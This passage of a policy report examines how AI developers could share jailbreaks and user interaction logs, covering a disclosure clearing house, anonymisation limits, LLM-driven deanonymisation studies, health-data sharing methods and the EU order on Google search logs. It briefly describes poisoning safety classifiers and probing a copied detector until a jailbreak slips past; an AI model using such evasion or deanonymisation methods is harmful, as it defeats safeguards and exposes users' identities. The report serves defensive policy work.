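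3. The clearing house rates the severity and sets a deadline. It could use the scale that Anthropic has drafted with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
4. At the deadline, the clearing house tests the attack again, along with new variations. It also asks B and C how many harmless requests their fixes block.
5. The clearing house records everyone who opens the text and deletes copies that nobody needs any longer.

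| Recipient | Material | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers whose models fail the test | Full attack text | Immediately |
| Developers whose models resist it | Test result and a general description | After the test |
| All members | Description of the weakness and advice on fixing it | After the fixes, or at the deadline |
| The public | Severity and time taken to fix it, without the attack text | After the fixes |

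The check in the second step isn't enough to protect the members' own classifiers. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupting 1% of a classifier's training data could make it block harmless requests or miss most jailbreaks. The corrupted submissions still worked as jailbreaks, so they could pass a test of whether the attack was real. Members should therefore also check the training examples they generate from a shared attack. Sangfor's system checks that each generated example has the right label, and a person confirms each new threat before the process starts.

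A could sometimes send B a trained detector instead of the attack text. The detector needs protection as well, because an attacker with a copy could privately try new wordings until one got past it. A could keep the detector on its own servers, but then B would have to send its users' prompts to A, which would be worse for privacy than sharing the jailbreak.

Developers of open-weight models should get the same warning so that they can improve the next version. But they can't fix copies that other people control, so the full text should stay restricted even after the deadline.

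The law should also forbid members from using a shared jailbreak in advertising or lobbying against the affected company. The ban shouldn't stop anyone from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, though the affected developer should normally get the technical details at the same time.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

The clearest sign of a leak would be a shared jailbreak appearing on a public forum before its deadline. The clearing house could give each recipient slightly different wording to trace the source. If the public wording matched one recipient's copy, that would be strong evidence of a leak, while different wording might mean that somebody had found the weakness independently.

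Several less obvious problems would also show up in the clearing house's records:

- **Slow fixes.** The same members repeatedly fail the test at the deadline. They should get less attack text until they improve, though still enough warning to protect their users.
- **Shallow fixes.** The original wording no longer works, but simple variations do.
- **Excessive blocking.** False refusals rise after each update, especially for people such as virologists and security testers.
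- **Unexplained access.** Staff open many attacks that don't affect their company's model.
- **One-sided sharing.** Some members collect jailbreaks but hardly ever contribute any, even though their own red teams are active.

A fall in submissions would be harder to interpret. Models might have become more difficult to break, or companies might have stopped looking because every discovery creates work and embarrassment. The clearing house could find out which by paying outside red-teamers to test all members' models the same way each year. If the testers still found serious jailbreaks easily, the members would probably be searching too little or not reporting what they found.

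## How far conversations can be made anonymous

Developers can rewrite a jailbreak so that it contains none of a customer's words, but a law that made them share real conversations would have to protect the people in them some other way. One way is to anonymise the conversations, which means altering them so that nobody can identify the people by means reasonably likely to be used. European data protection law doesn't apply to data that meets this standard, so companies have a good reason to say that theirs does. But people reveal who they are without giving their names, and language models can now find the clues cheaply.

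### What people tell chatbots

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (August 2026) reported a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults. Among those who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as a close friend, parent or doctor. The figure was 43% for parents with children at home. DuckDuckGo sells private search and AI chat, so it benefits from such findings. The survey also doesn't show how often people confide in chatbots.

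Such conversations may be a small part of the total. In 2025, economists at OpenAI and Harvard sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share came to nearly 50 million a day.

Sorting conversations by topic also misses personal details that people reveal during unrelated tasks. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in a sample from the public WildChat collection. Personal details appeared in 48% of translation tasks and 16% of code-editing tasks, presumably because people paste in whole letters and files. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats, so people who expect privacy may well reveal more.

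### Removing names and details

A developer first removes the account data, which is easy because it sits in separate fields. Software then searches the conversation itself for identifying details. It can recognise card numbers and email addresses by their format, but needs a trained model to recognise most names of people, places and companies. The developer can also make details less specific, for example by replacing an age with a ten-year range, and remove whatever is still too revealing.

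The table applies these steps to an invented message.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Priya Nair, 41, and I run the only bat-virus laboratory in Leeds. My sister Anita's seizures have come back since her divorce. |
| Names and numbers masked | I'm [name], [age], and I run the only bat-virus laboratory in [city]. My sister [name]'s seizures have come back since her divorce. |
| Details generalised | I'm a scientist in my forties in northern England. My sister's illness has come back. |
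| Most details suppressed | A scientist asks about a relative's health. |

The masked version still mentions the only bat-virus laboratory in a city, which may be enough to identify the laboratory's head with a search engine. The last version protects both sisters much better, but nobody could use it to judge whether the chatbot gave sound medical advice.

Detection software also makes mistakes. In 2017 Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues tested a neural network on two collections of medical notes, and it missed about 0.8% of identifiers in one and 2.6% in the other. Software probably misses more in chats, which are less uniform. Microsoft warns that Presidio, its free detection tool, may not find everything. If 20 million conversations contained one identifier each, a tool that missed 1% would leave 200,000 identifiers in place.

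### Hiding people in groups

For data in tables, k-anonymity is a way to decide how much to generalise. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. In this invented example, k is 3.

| Age | Home | Job | Asked about | Published attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Leeds | Nurse | Debt | 30s, Yorkshire, health worker |
| 37 | York | Paramedic | Divorce | 30s, Yorkshire, health worker |
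| 39 | Bradford | Pharmacist | Visas | 30s, Yorkshire, health worker |
| 52 | Bristol | Plumber | Gambling | 50s, South West England, building trade |
| 55 | Bath | Electrician | Gambling | 50s, South West England, building trade |
| 58 | Exeter | Roofer | Gambling | 50s, South West England, building trade |
| 71 | Hull | Falconer | Adoption | None, record removed |

A reader who knows that the nurse is in the data can't tell which of three questions she asked. The plumber has less protection because everyone in the plumber's group asked about gambling. A reader who knows that the plumber is in the data can tell what the plumber asked about without identifying the record.

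The method also requires someone to decide in advance which attributes could identify a person, and almost any detail in a conversation could. Suppose a user mentions living in Leeds, working as a nurse, having twins and coming from Portugal. About 800,000 people live in Leeds. If one in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins, one in 200 comes from Portugal, and these facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit the description is 0.8, so the user may well be the only one.

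A long message contains many identifying details, and its exact wording is almost always unique. To make it match even two other messages, a developer would have to reduce it to something like "a scientist asks about a relative's health". k-anonymity therefore works for summaries of conversations but hardly ever for the conversations themselves.

### The AOL searches

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users for researchers, with names replaced by numbers. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a court filing against the newspaper. She was a 62-year-old widow in Georgia who had searched for landscapers in her small town and for people with her surname. She had also looked up her friends' illnesses, which a stranger could easily have taken for her own. AOL withdrew the data within days, but others had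 already copied it.

The identification of one user shows that replacing a name with a code gives little protection when the same code links months of searches, but it doesn't show how many other users someone could have named. The reporters needed only time and some outside information. For years, the main protection for everyone else was the time this takes.

### Language models as investigators

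Language models have removed much of that protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user and access to the web. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

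Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 interviews about AI at work, based on public details of real people. These people had identified themselves on Reddit, so the researchers knew who each interview was about. The interviews left out names, but the best models still identified 47% to 48% of the people.

The table gives these results and Lermen and colleagues' other main tests. "Found" is the share of people the models correctly identified, and "correct" is the share of the models' answers that were right.

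| People sought | Candidates | Found | Correct | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | Anyone | 67% | 90% | Web search |
| 987 owners of LinkedIn profiles | About 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 99% | The profiles |
| 5,000 Reddit users | 10,000 sets of later posts | About a third | 99% | Posts at least a year apart |
| 9,781 Reddit users discussing films | 9,781 sets of posts in other film forums | 2.8% | 99% | Opinions about films |
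| 33 interviewed scientists | Anyone | 27% | 82%, by the researchers' judgement | Web search |
| 822 people in machine-written interviews | Anyone | 47–48% for the best models | 89–97% of confident answers | Web search |

These rates probably exaggerate the risk to ordinary users, because most of the tests needed people whose identities the researchers could check, such as those who had linked a forum account to LinkedIn and so weren't trying to hide. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details, and matched only 43, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts, but nobody confirmed the matches.

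At that rate, 20 million conversations would produce 680,000 matches. The number could be far lower, because the interviews began by asking about people's work and most chats don't. It could be higher if each log contained months of one person's conversations. In the film test, the share of people found at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for those who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed at least ten. A developer can reduce this risk by giving every conversation a new code instead of one code per user, but recipients then can't follow a project that someone has split across several sessions.

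Some people are also much easier to identify than others. Counting only confident answers, Wen and Li's models identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors, probably because the web describes professors' research in detail. This is a problem for sharing flagged conversations, because virologists whose conversations are wrongly flagged would be among the easiest people to identify.

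### How much editing helps

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their interviews, all of which at least one model had identified before.

| Change to the text | Identified, average of 12 model set-ups | Identified by the most successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar details masked with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% | 55.9% |
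| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking names is standard practice when publishing conversations, but it gave little protection here because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases. Removing passages worked better. A small model trained to find the phrases that earlier attacks had relied on removed only 2.6% of the text. Adding false details worked about as well on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. It also makes the text less useful for research.

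The risk grows after publication, because newer models can identify more people and nobody can edit copies that others already hold. On the unedited versions of these 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95%. Blocking internet access doesn't fully prevent identification. Three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of all 822 people using only what they had learned in training.

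Failed attempts to identify someone from a conversation can also cause harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but a model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases. A company that closed accounts based on such a match would punish someone who took no part in the conversation.

AI developers that received shared logs could identify people more easily than these researchers could. If a person uses models from both developer A and developer B, B can compare A's anonymized conversations with its own, which are linked to names and payment cards. The closest test to this is the one with Reddit histories, where the system matched about a third of users with very few mistakes.

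Advertising companies may also hold information that helps identify people in shared logs. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* that six of nine chatbot websites sent other companies data such as conversation titles, prompts or screenshots, often with lasting user identifiers. A company with a title and an identifier might be able to recognise the full conversation in a shared dataset. Anyone testing whether logs are anonymous should therefore consider what the likely recipients already know.

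### Twenty million conversations in court

OpenAI has already had to give its users' conversations to opponents in a lawsuit. The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's filing, they first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. The sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

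In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample of 20 million conversations in de-identified form, meaning without names and similar details but with no guarantee of anonymity. A protective order also limited what the parties could do with the conversations. OpenAI objected that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200. It offered to search for those and hand over nothing else.

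District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He rejected OpenAI's argument that it would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls. Stein considered users' privacy interest weaker here because they had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business.

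The de-identification went badly. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI's first delivery contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put the number at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The motion gives only the publishers' side, but it quotes Wang's remarks from the hearing transcript. A law that required anonymisation without specifying how much could lead to the same dispute, particularly if the developer sending the logs did not want to share them.

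In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference. Users therefore couldn't easily find out how the court would protect them. The case hasn't ended, and in November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

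The order is a poor precedent for sharing logs between developers. The court allowed disclosure for one lawsuit, under its supervision, to publishers that don't have hundreds of millions of chatbot accounts to compare the logs with. A sharing duty would send new logs to direct competitors for as long as the law remained in force. Stein's reasoning also suggests that a clearing house couldn't count on users' privacy to protect its logs from litigants. Storing fewer conversations would limit what a court could order it to hand over.

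### Other people in the conversation

The scientist in the invented message chose to use a chatbot, but her sister didn't and may never learn that a company has a record of her seizures. The sister also can't delete or correct the conversation. Being able to correct it could matter a great deal if, for example, a user going through a divorce falsely accuses their husband of violence and a reader works out who he is.

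Protecting these people is also technically harder. A developer knows its customer's name and email address and can search the text for them, but it has no list of the customer's relatives, patients or debtors. Even removing their names may not be enough, because anyone who identifies the scientist can probably find her sister.

Users' consent is a good basis for sharing what they say about themselves, but developers would still have to remove what they say about others. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, by a team at New York University, overlooks this. It proposes that users donate their chatbot logs to research, and argues that this raises no complex privacy questions because the logs don't contain friends' posts, as social media feeds do, and because OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of their prompts and the answers. But the user in Leeds who uploaded a spreadsheet may own the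 prompt and still have no right to publish 340 people's debts.

### Whether people would ask less

People may stop asking sensitive questions if they expect somebody to read them. The best evidence is how people behaved after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by a few percent. Both studies compared these subjects with less sensitive ones, so a general change in internet use probably doesn't explain the declines.

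Neither study concerned chatbots, and secret government surveillance is more frightening than an exchange between companies that already review chats. But only 25% of people in DuckDuckGo's survey realised that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Many users probably think their chats are more private than they are, and a well-publicised sharing law could suddenly correct that belief. People with embarrassing but legitimate questions about an illness, a debt or a violent partner would be the most likely to stop asking them. A determined criminal could switch to an open-weight model and lose little.

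### Which uses survive

Strong anonymisation leaves little more than counts, broad summaries and examples that somebody has rewritten. That is enough for some purposes.

| Purpose | What it needs | Possible after strong anonymisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting types of misuse | Totals, without very small groups | Yes |
| Learning what people use chatbots for | Topics and broad summaries | Yes |
| Training a classifier against a new jailbreak | Rewritten examples | Yes |
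| Judging whether a refusal was reasonable | Exact wording and context | Sometimes |
| Connecting parts of a project split between developers | A link between one person's accounts | No |
| Finding a banned user at another company | An email address, payment card or device | No |

If developer A bans a saboteur and warns developer B, the warning has to include identifiers, because B can't find the saboteur's account from an anonymised conversation, however much of it A sends. A law that also allowed developers to share anonymised data for research should keep that data separate from such warnings. Otherwise, a recipient could use the details in a warning to work out which "anonymous" records belong to the saboteur.

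## Analysing data without handing it over: methods from health research

Health researchers also need sensitive records from organisations that compete with each other. To find out whether a drug harms one patient in 10,000, they need data from many hospitals and insurers, which can't simply publish their patients' records. Researchers have developed ways to remove identities from records, to run an analysis at each organisation instead of collecting the data in one place, and to let outsiders study records on computers that prevent copying. AI developers could use versions of all three.

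### Two American tests and a European number

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, lets hospitals and insurers share de-identified records much more freely than identifiable ones. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2021) describes two ways to de-identify records.

The "safe harbor" route requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, full dates, phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, photographs of faces and any other unique code or characteristic. Parts of identifiers count too, so a dataset with patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers would fail, as JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance* explains. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.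 HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.

HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbot logs, but a legislature might copy its safe harbor for them because a list of identifiers is easy to check. This would protect users poorly, because software could easily leave in a phrase like the invented scientist's "the only bat-virus laboratory". A hospital clerk who read that phrase would know that it identified the patient. A developer that processes millions of logs automatically could say it didn't know they contained any such phrase, because nobody had read the conversations.

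The other route is "expert determination", in which someone with statistical training alters the data, measures the remaining risk of identification and documents why it is "very small". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Escaping HIPAA* (2012) notes that the expert may consider contracts with the recipient, and that this route can preserve more dates and places. Expert determination suits AI logs better because the expert can account for what a rival developer already knows about the same people. But the developer would normally choose and pay the expert, and HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

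The European Medicines Agency uses the figure 0.09 for medical data. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon explain in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* that this corresponds to k-anonymity with groups of 11. If 11 records look the same, a random guess picks the right one with a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Lison and colleagues call this threshold conservative, but it may not be for AI logs. At that level of risk, someone who guessed the identity behind every record would be right about 45 times in a 500-patient trial and about 1.8 million times in a set of 20 million conversations. The threshold, like k-anonymity in general, is also mainly useful for tables and summaries.

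### How Sentinel sends the question to the data

In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to monitor the safety of medicines already on sale. The FDA built Sentinel, a network that includes competing health companies such as Optum and Kaiser Permanente. Each company converts a copy of its records to a common format and keeps that copy.

One Sentinel study began when FDA staff read about a baby whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low after treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. They wanted to know how many children took such drugs and how often this happened. The Sentinel Initiative describes the route that such a question takes:

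1. The FDA sends a study design to Sentinel's operations centre.
2. The centre sends the same analysis program to each company that holds suitable data.
3. Each company runs the program on its own records.
4. The companies return de-identified results, normally totals.
5. The centre combines the results and reports to the FDA.

After considering these results and other evidence, the FDA added a warning about low blood sugar in children to the labels of beta-blockers.

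According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), the network held records for 371 million patient identifiers in April 2024, though a person who changes insurer may have more than one. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* says that the network is currently adding new data for about 138.7 million people. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA worked on 86 studies through Sentinel. These studies contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 of them the FDA decided it didn't need to act.

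The operations centre was assessing its own work but was frank about the failures. In those three years the FDA found Sentinel's main system inadequate for 134 safety concerns. Leaving aside a group of pregnancy questions, 60 concerns required clinical details such as laboratory results, which insurance claims lack. Another 25 required information from doctors' written notes, and 25 required longer follow-up of patients than the data allowed. Linking records from different sources could help with the last problem, which resembles the difficulty of tracking a banned user who moves to another developer.

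The trouble with written notes matters most for AI, because interaction logs are mostly text. One Sentinel project labelled 4,200 notes by hand and used them to train software that searched more than 17 million notes from about 109,000 asthma patients. The software found considerably more psychiatric problems than insurance claims alone had shown. In another project, software scored about 0.77 out of 1 at finding suicide attempts in records but only 0.31 at finding unusual behaviour during sleep. AI developers should expect accuracy to vary similarly between kinds of misuse.

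Totals aren't always enough either. When a Sentinel analysis linked the migraine drug erenumab to a type of brain disease, the FDA looked at individual patients' histories before concluding that the drug probably wasn't the cause. Sentinel chose partners for its work on written notes partly because they could share raw data. A similar network for AI would need rules for cases where someone has to read a conversation.

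### Europe's permits and secure computers

Under the European Health Data Space, the European Union will require hospitals, registries, makers of wellness apps and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes, with exemptions for individual researchers and very small companies. A public body in each country decides who may use the data and issues permits.

Permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research, which can include training and testing AI systems for health care. The law forbids using the data to advertise, to offer people worse insurance terms or to make any decision that harms the people in it. Applicants get pseudonymised records only if anonymised data wouldn't be enough, and they may not try to identify anyone.

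Permit holders must work in a secure processing environment, a computer system that only named people can access. It records what they do, and they can take out only results that contain no personal data. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, though this doesn't affect permits already issued. For some important purposes, countries may still let public bodies use data from patients who have opted out.

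| European health rule | Equivalent for AI logs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for a stated purpose | Approval to study how teenagers use chatbots | Suits research but is too slow for warnings |
| Secure processing environment | Outsiders read one developer's logs on controlled computers | Lets an auditor judge a disputed ban without taking a copy |
| No decisions that harm individuals | No account closures based on the data | Protects users but rules out action against offenders |
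| Right to opt out | Users withdraw their conversations | Offenders would probably withdraw first |
| Refusal if trade secrets face a serious risk that safeguards can't remove | No access to outputs that a rival could use for distillation | Protects developers but gives them a reason to object |

The public body has three months to decide on an application and can take three more. Once it receives the data, it has two months to provide them to the applicant, who could therefore wait five months or more even if everyone meets their deadlines. That delay is acceptable for a study of teenagers but too long for warning developer B about the saboteur.

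Nobody can yet say how well the system works. It became law in March 2025, but its rules on research and similar uses start in March 2029 for most data and in March 2031 for the rest, such as genetic data, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*. Organisations outside the EU can apply to join in 2035. The details are still changing. ESWI's *Implementation dialogue European Health Data Space Regulation* reports that the Commission met companies, researchers and patient groups in June 2026 to discuss their preparations and possible simplifications. In September the Commission took comments on draft technical rules for the network that will connect the national systems, according to Europalov's Norwegian notice *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

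### America's ban on information blocking

The nearest thing in health care to a sharing duty between competitors is the US ban on "information blocking". A hospital or software company can make it harder for patients to leave by keeping their records from its rivals. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 therefore prohibits practices that are likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban has exceptions, including some for protecting privacy and security, according to HHS's *Enforcement Alert*. Reed Smith's *HHS announces crackdown on health data blocking* gave the number as nine in September 2025.

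Software developers and health information exchanges can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*. *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman and Franco, 2026), published in Birmingham Medical News, found no enforcement between 2021 and February 2026, despite nearly 1,600 complaints. It reports that investigations have since begun and that developers may also lose their software's certification. The threat of penalties may have persuaded some companies to share during those years, but a large statutory fine clearly doesn't guarantee enforcement.

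Enforcement would be even harder for AI logs. A doctor who asks for a patient's record knows when it doesn't arrive and can complain, but Developer B wouldn't know that A had banned the saboteur, so it couldn't complain that A hadn't warned it. The exceptions would also be easier to abuse, because an unwilling developer would give privacy and security as its reasons for withholding its logs.

### Running the same query at every developer

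A Sentinel-style network for AI would work best when developers knew what to look for. If developer A discovered a new jailbreak, a clearing house could send every developer the same detector and ask how many accounts had used the jailbreak in the past 30 days. If A found 40, B 2,300 and C none, B would know it had an urgent problem. The clearing house would receive only these counts, and each company's conversations would stay with that company.

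The main difficulty is agreeing on definitions. One developer may count a conversation as a single session while another starts a new session after an hour. Someone would also have to test the detector on each company's logs, since it can make different mistakes on programmers' requests than on teenagers' chats. Sentinel publishes its results and much of its code, but an AI network would have to keep its detectors secret from attackers.

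The network would also need limits on the queries it accepts. A government could use it to find out how many people had discussed a protest or an abortion. Developers should be able to refuse such queries, and an independent body should approve every query in advance.

Totals would be little help in finding the saboteur. If the clearing house asked how many accounts had requested a program for that type of pump controller, B might report 212, nearly all of them belonging to engineers. A query also can't search logs that a developer has deleted or never stored.

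### Summaries made inside each company

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to find patterns in user conversations that a query would miss because nobody had thought to look for them. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for personal information. Staff can therefore study how people use the model without reading their conversations.

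In a test on nearly 20,000 machine-written conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It has also detected misuse that looked harmless in single conversations, including a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines. Developers could exchange descriptions of such groups of accounts. One developer might tell another that several hundred accounts were using almost identical words to ask for an expert data analyst's reasoning, and the second could check its own logs for the same distillation campaign.

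Computing is cheap, at roughly $50 per 100,000 conversations in Anthropic's original estimate. Checking the results is the greater burden, because a model can summarise a conversation incorrectly or leave a revealing detail in the summary. Clio would also probably miss the saboteur, since one person is too few to form a group. Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more cases of rare misuse, but the descriptions would be more likely to identify someone.

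Later work follows the same approach. Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. In 2025, OpenAI and Harvard economists also used software to classify ChatGPT messages so that researchers didn't have to read them. The same year, Google researchers presented Urania, which groups conversations as Clio does but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person.

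### Adding noise to published counts

Even plain totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose a developer reports that 12 users in Leeds asked about bat viruses and that 11 of them don't run a laboratory. Both groups meet the European Medicines Agency's threshold, but subtraction shows that one of the 12 runs a laboratory.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to each count. The noise must be large enough that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and the developer chooses ε. A smaller ε brings this factor closer to 1, which gives more privacy but less accuracy. The table assumes that each person can change the count by at most one and that the developer uses the standard method, Laplace noise.

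| ε | Largest change in probability | Average error | Error for a count of 40 | Error for a count of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 times | 1 | 2.5% | 0.0025% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10 | 25% | 0.025% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 100 | 250% | 0.25% |

Adding noise works very well for large counts, such as the number of accounts banned for spam, but badly for rare and serious misuse, since an average error of 10 would hide a rise from one attempted biological attack to five. Developers should report such cases confidentially instead of publishing a noisy number.

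Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the same person could appear in ten counts, each with an ε of 0.1, the combined guarantee is only an ε of 1. A law that required monthly figures would need to limit ε for the whole year as well as for each figure. It should also require counts of people instead of accounts where possible, because somebody with 50 accounts could change a count by 50, and giving them the same protection would take 50 times as much noise.

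### Matching banned accounts without exchanging lists

B cannot use any of these methods to find out which customer A has banned, but it could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Exchanging ordinary hashes of email addresses would be less safe, because B could hash millions of addresses from old data leaks and see which ones were on A's list.

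Suppose A has banned three accounts and B wants to check two of its customers. The companies use the same public formula to turn each email address into a number. A raises its numbers to a secret power, 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. B does the same with its own secret power, 5. They then exchange the results, and each company repeats its calculation on the other's numbers.

| List | Account | Starting number | After the owner's step | After the other company's step |
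|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's bans | Saboteur | 2 | 8 | **16** |
| A's bans | Phisher | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A's bans | Reseller | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| B's customers | Saboteur | 2 | 9 | **16** |
| B's customers | Engineer | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The saboteur's two entries match because the order of the steps doesn't matter. Both (2³)⁵ and (2⁵)³ equal 2¹⁵, which leaves a remainder of 16. A returns B's numbers in their original order, so B can see which of its customers matched. B learns that A has banned three accounts but not who the phisher and the reseller are. A learns only that B checked two accounts. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers.

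The computing requirements are small. At 32 bytes per account, a list of 100 million customers takes up 3.2 gigabytes. Preventing abuse is harder. B could add the email addresses of journalists or a rival's employees to its list to find out whether A had banned them, so an auditor would have to check that B entered only its own customers. A match also doesn't show why A banned the account, so A would still have to send a brief reason.

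The saboteur can avoid a match by using a new email address. The companies could also compare payment cards and devices, but people share these, so more innocent customers would match. And if A had never noticed the conversation about the pumps, the saboteur wouldn't be on its list.

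## The European order that makes Google share search logs

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival search engines daily records of what people in Europe search for and which results they click on. Most of the methods from health research leave records where they are, whereas this order sends them to other companies. It is probably the closest worked example of a duty to share interaction logs between competitors, although its purpose is to promote competition, not safety.

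The order is based on Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on dominant technology companies. Google must give other search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", and must anonymise any personal data. The July decision sets out in more than 300 pages how Google has to comply, but doesn't accuse it of breaking the law. PPC Land, a marketing news site, has described the reasoning in detail.

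Companies improve their search engines by studying what users do. If many people search for "jaguar" and then right away search for the car maker, the engine starts suggesting the second query. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide and Microsoft's Bing about 5%, so Google collects far more of this data. The gap matters most for unusual queries, which a small engine may never receive.

### What Google offered first

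Google began selling a dataset in March 2024, when the duty took effect. The dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This rule and a minimum of five viewers per result removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and 30% to 40% of total search volume. The first figure is higher because a popular query such as "weather" counts once among unique queries but millions of times in the volume.

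Rivals found the remaining data nearly worthless. *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, reports that DuckDuckGo said at a workshop in July 2025 that more than 99% of distinct queries were missing. The data was four and a half months old on average, and a full quarterly set cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. One company bought a licence, and it took only a small sample.

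A company that has to help its rivals can technically comply with a sharing law by providing data that nobody wants, and it can cite privacy as a respectable reason. The billions of redactions in OpenAI's first delivery of chat logs to the news publishers had a similar effect.

### Who can receive the data

Under the new rules, a recipient must have run a search engine in the EU for at least two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. Either way, it needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* adds that Google can reject companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. Recipients must keep the data in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours) or somewhere with equivalent protection.

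AI chatbots that search the web qualify too. Google argued that they are virtual assistants, but the Commission replied that they combine a language model that writes the answer with a search component that crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any other search engine. OpenAI could therefore apply for Google's data. *Rolling with the Punches* warned in April that this might further strengthen chatbots against small search engines, which the law was also supposed to help.

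Google checks whether applicants qualify. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a commentary on the final measures, calls this inappropriate for the test of foreign control, because governments judge that using intelligence a private company lacks. An AI law should avoid this mistake. If Anthropic could decide whether xAI was trustworthy enough to receive warnings, xAI would have good reason to distrust the decision.

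### What they get and what they may do with it

The order's main principle is that Google must share, after anonymisation, the same data it collects to improve its own search engine. For each search, this includes the text, language, device type and region, the results shown and their positions, and how the user clicked, scrolled and hovered. Recipients also learn where advertisements appeared, but they do not receive the web addresses the advertisements led to or Google's algorithms.

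The final rules also cover searches in AI Mode, where users can hold a conversation with Google's search engine, but only the first query of each session. The Knight Georgetown Institute (2026), a technology policy centre, had asked the Commission to clarify how the April draft treated AI prompts and outputs.

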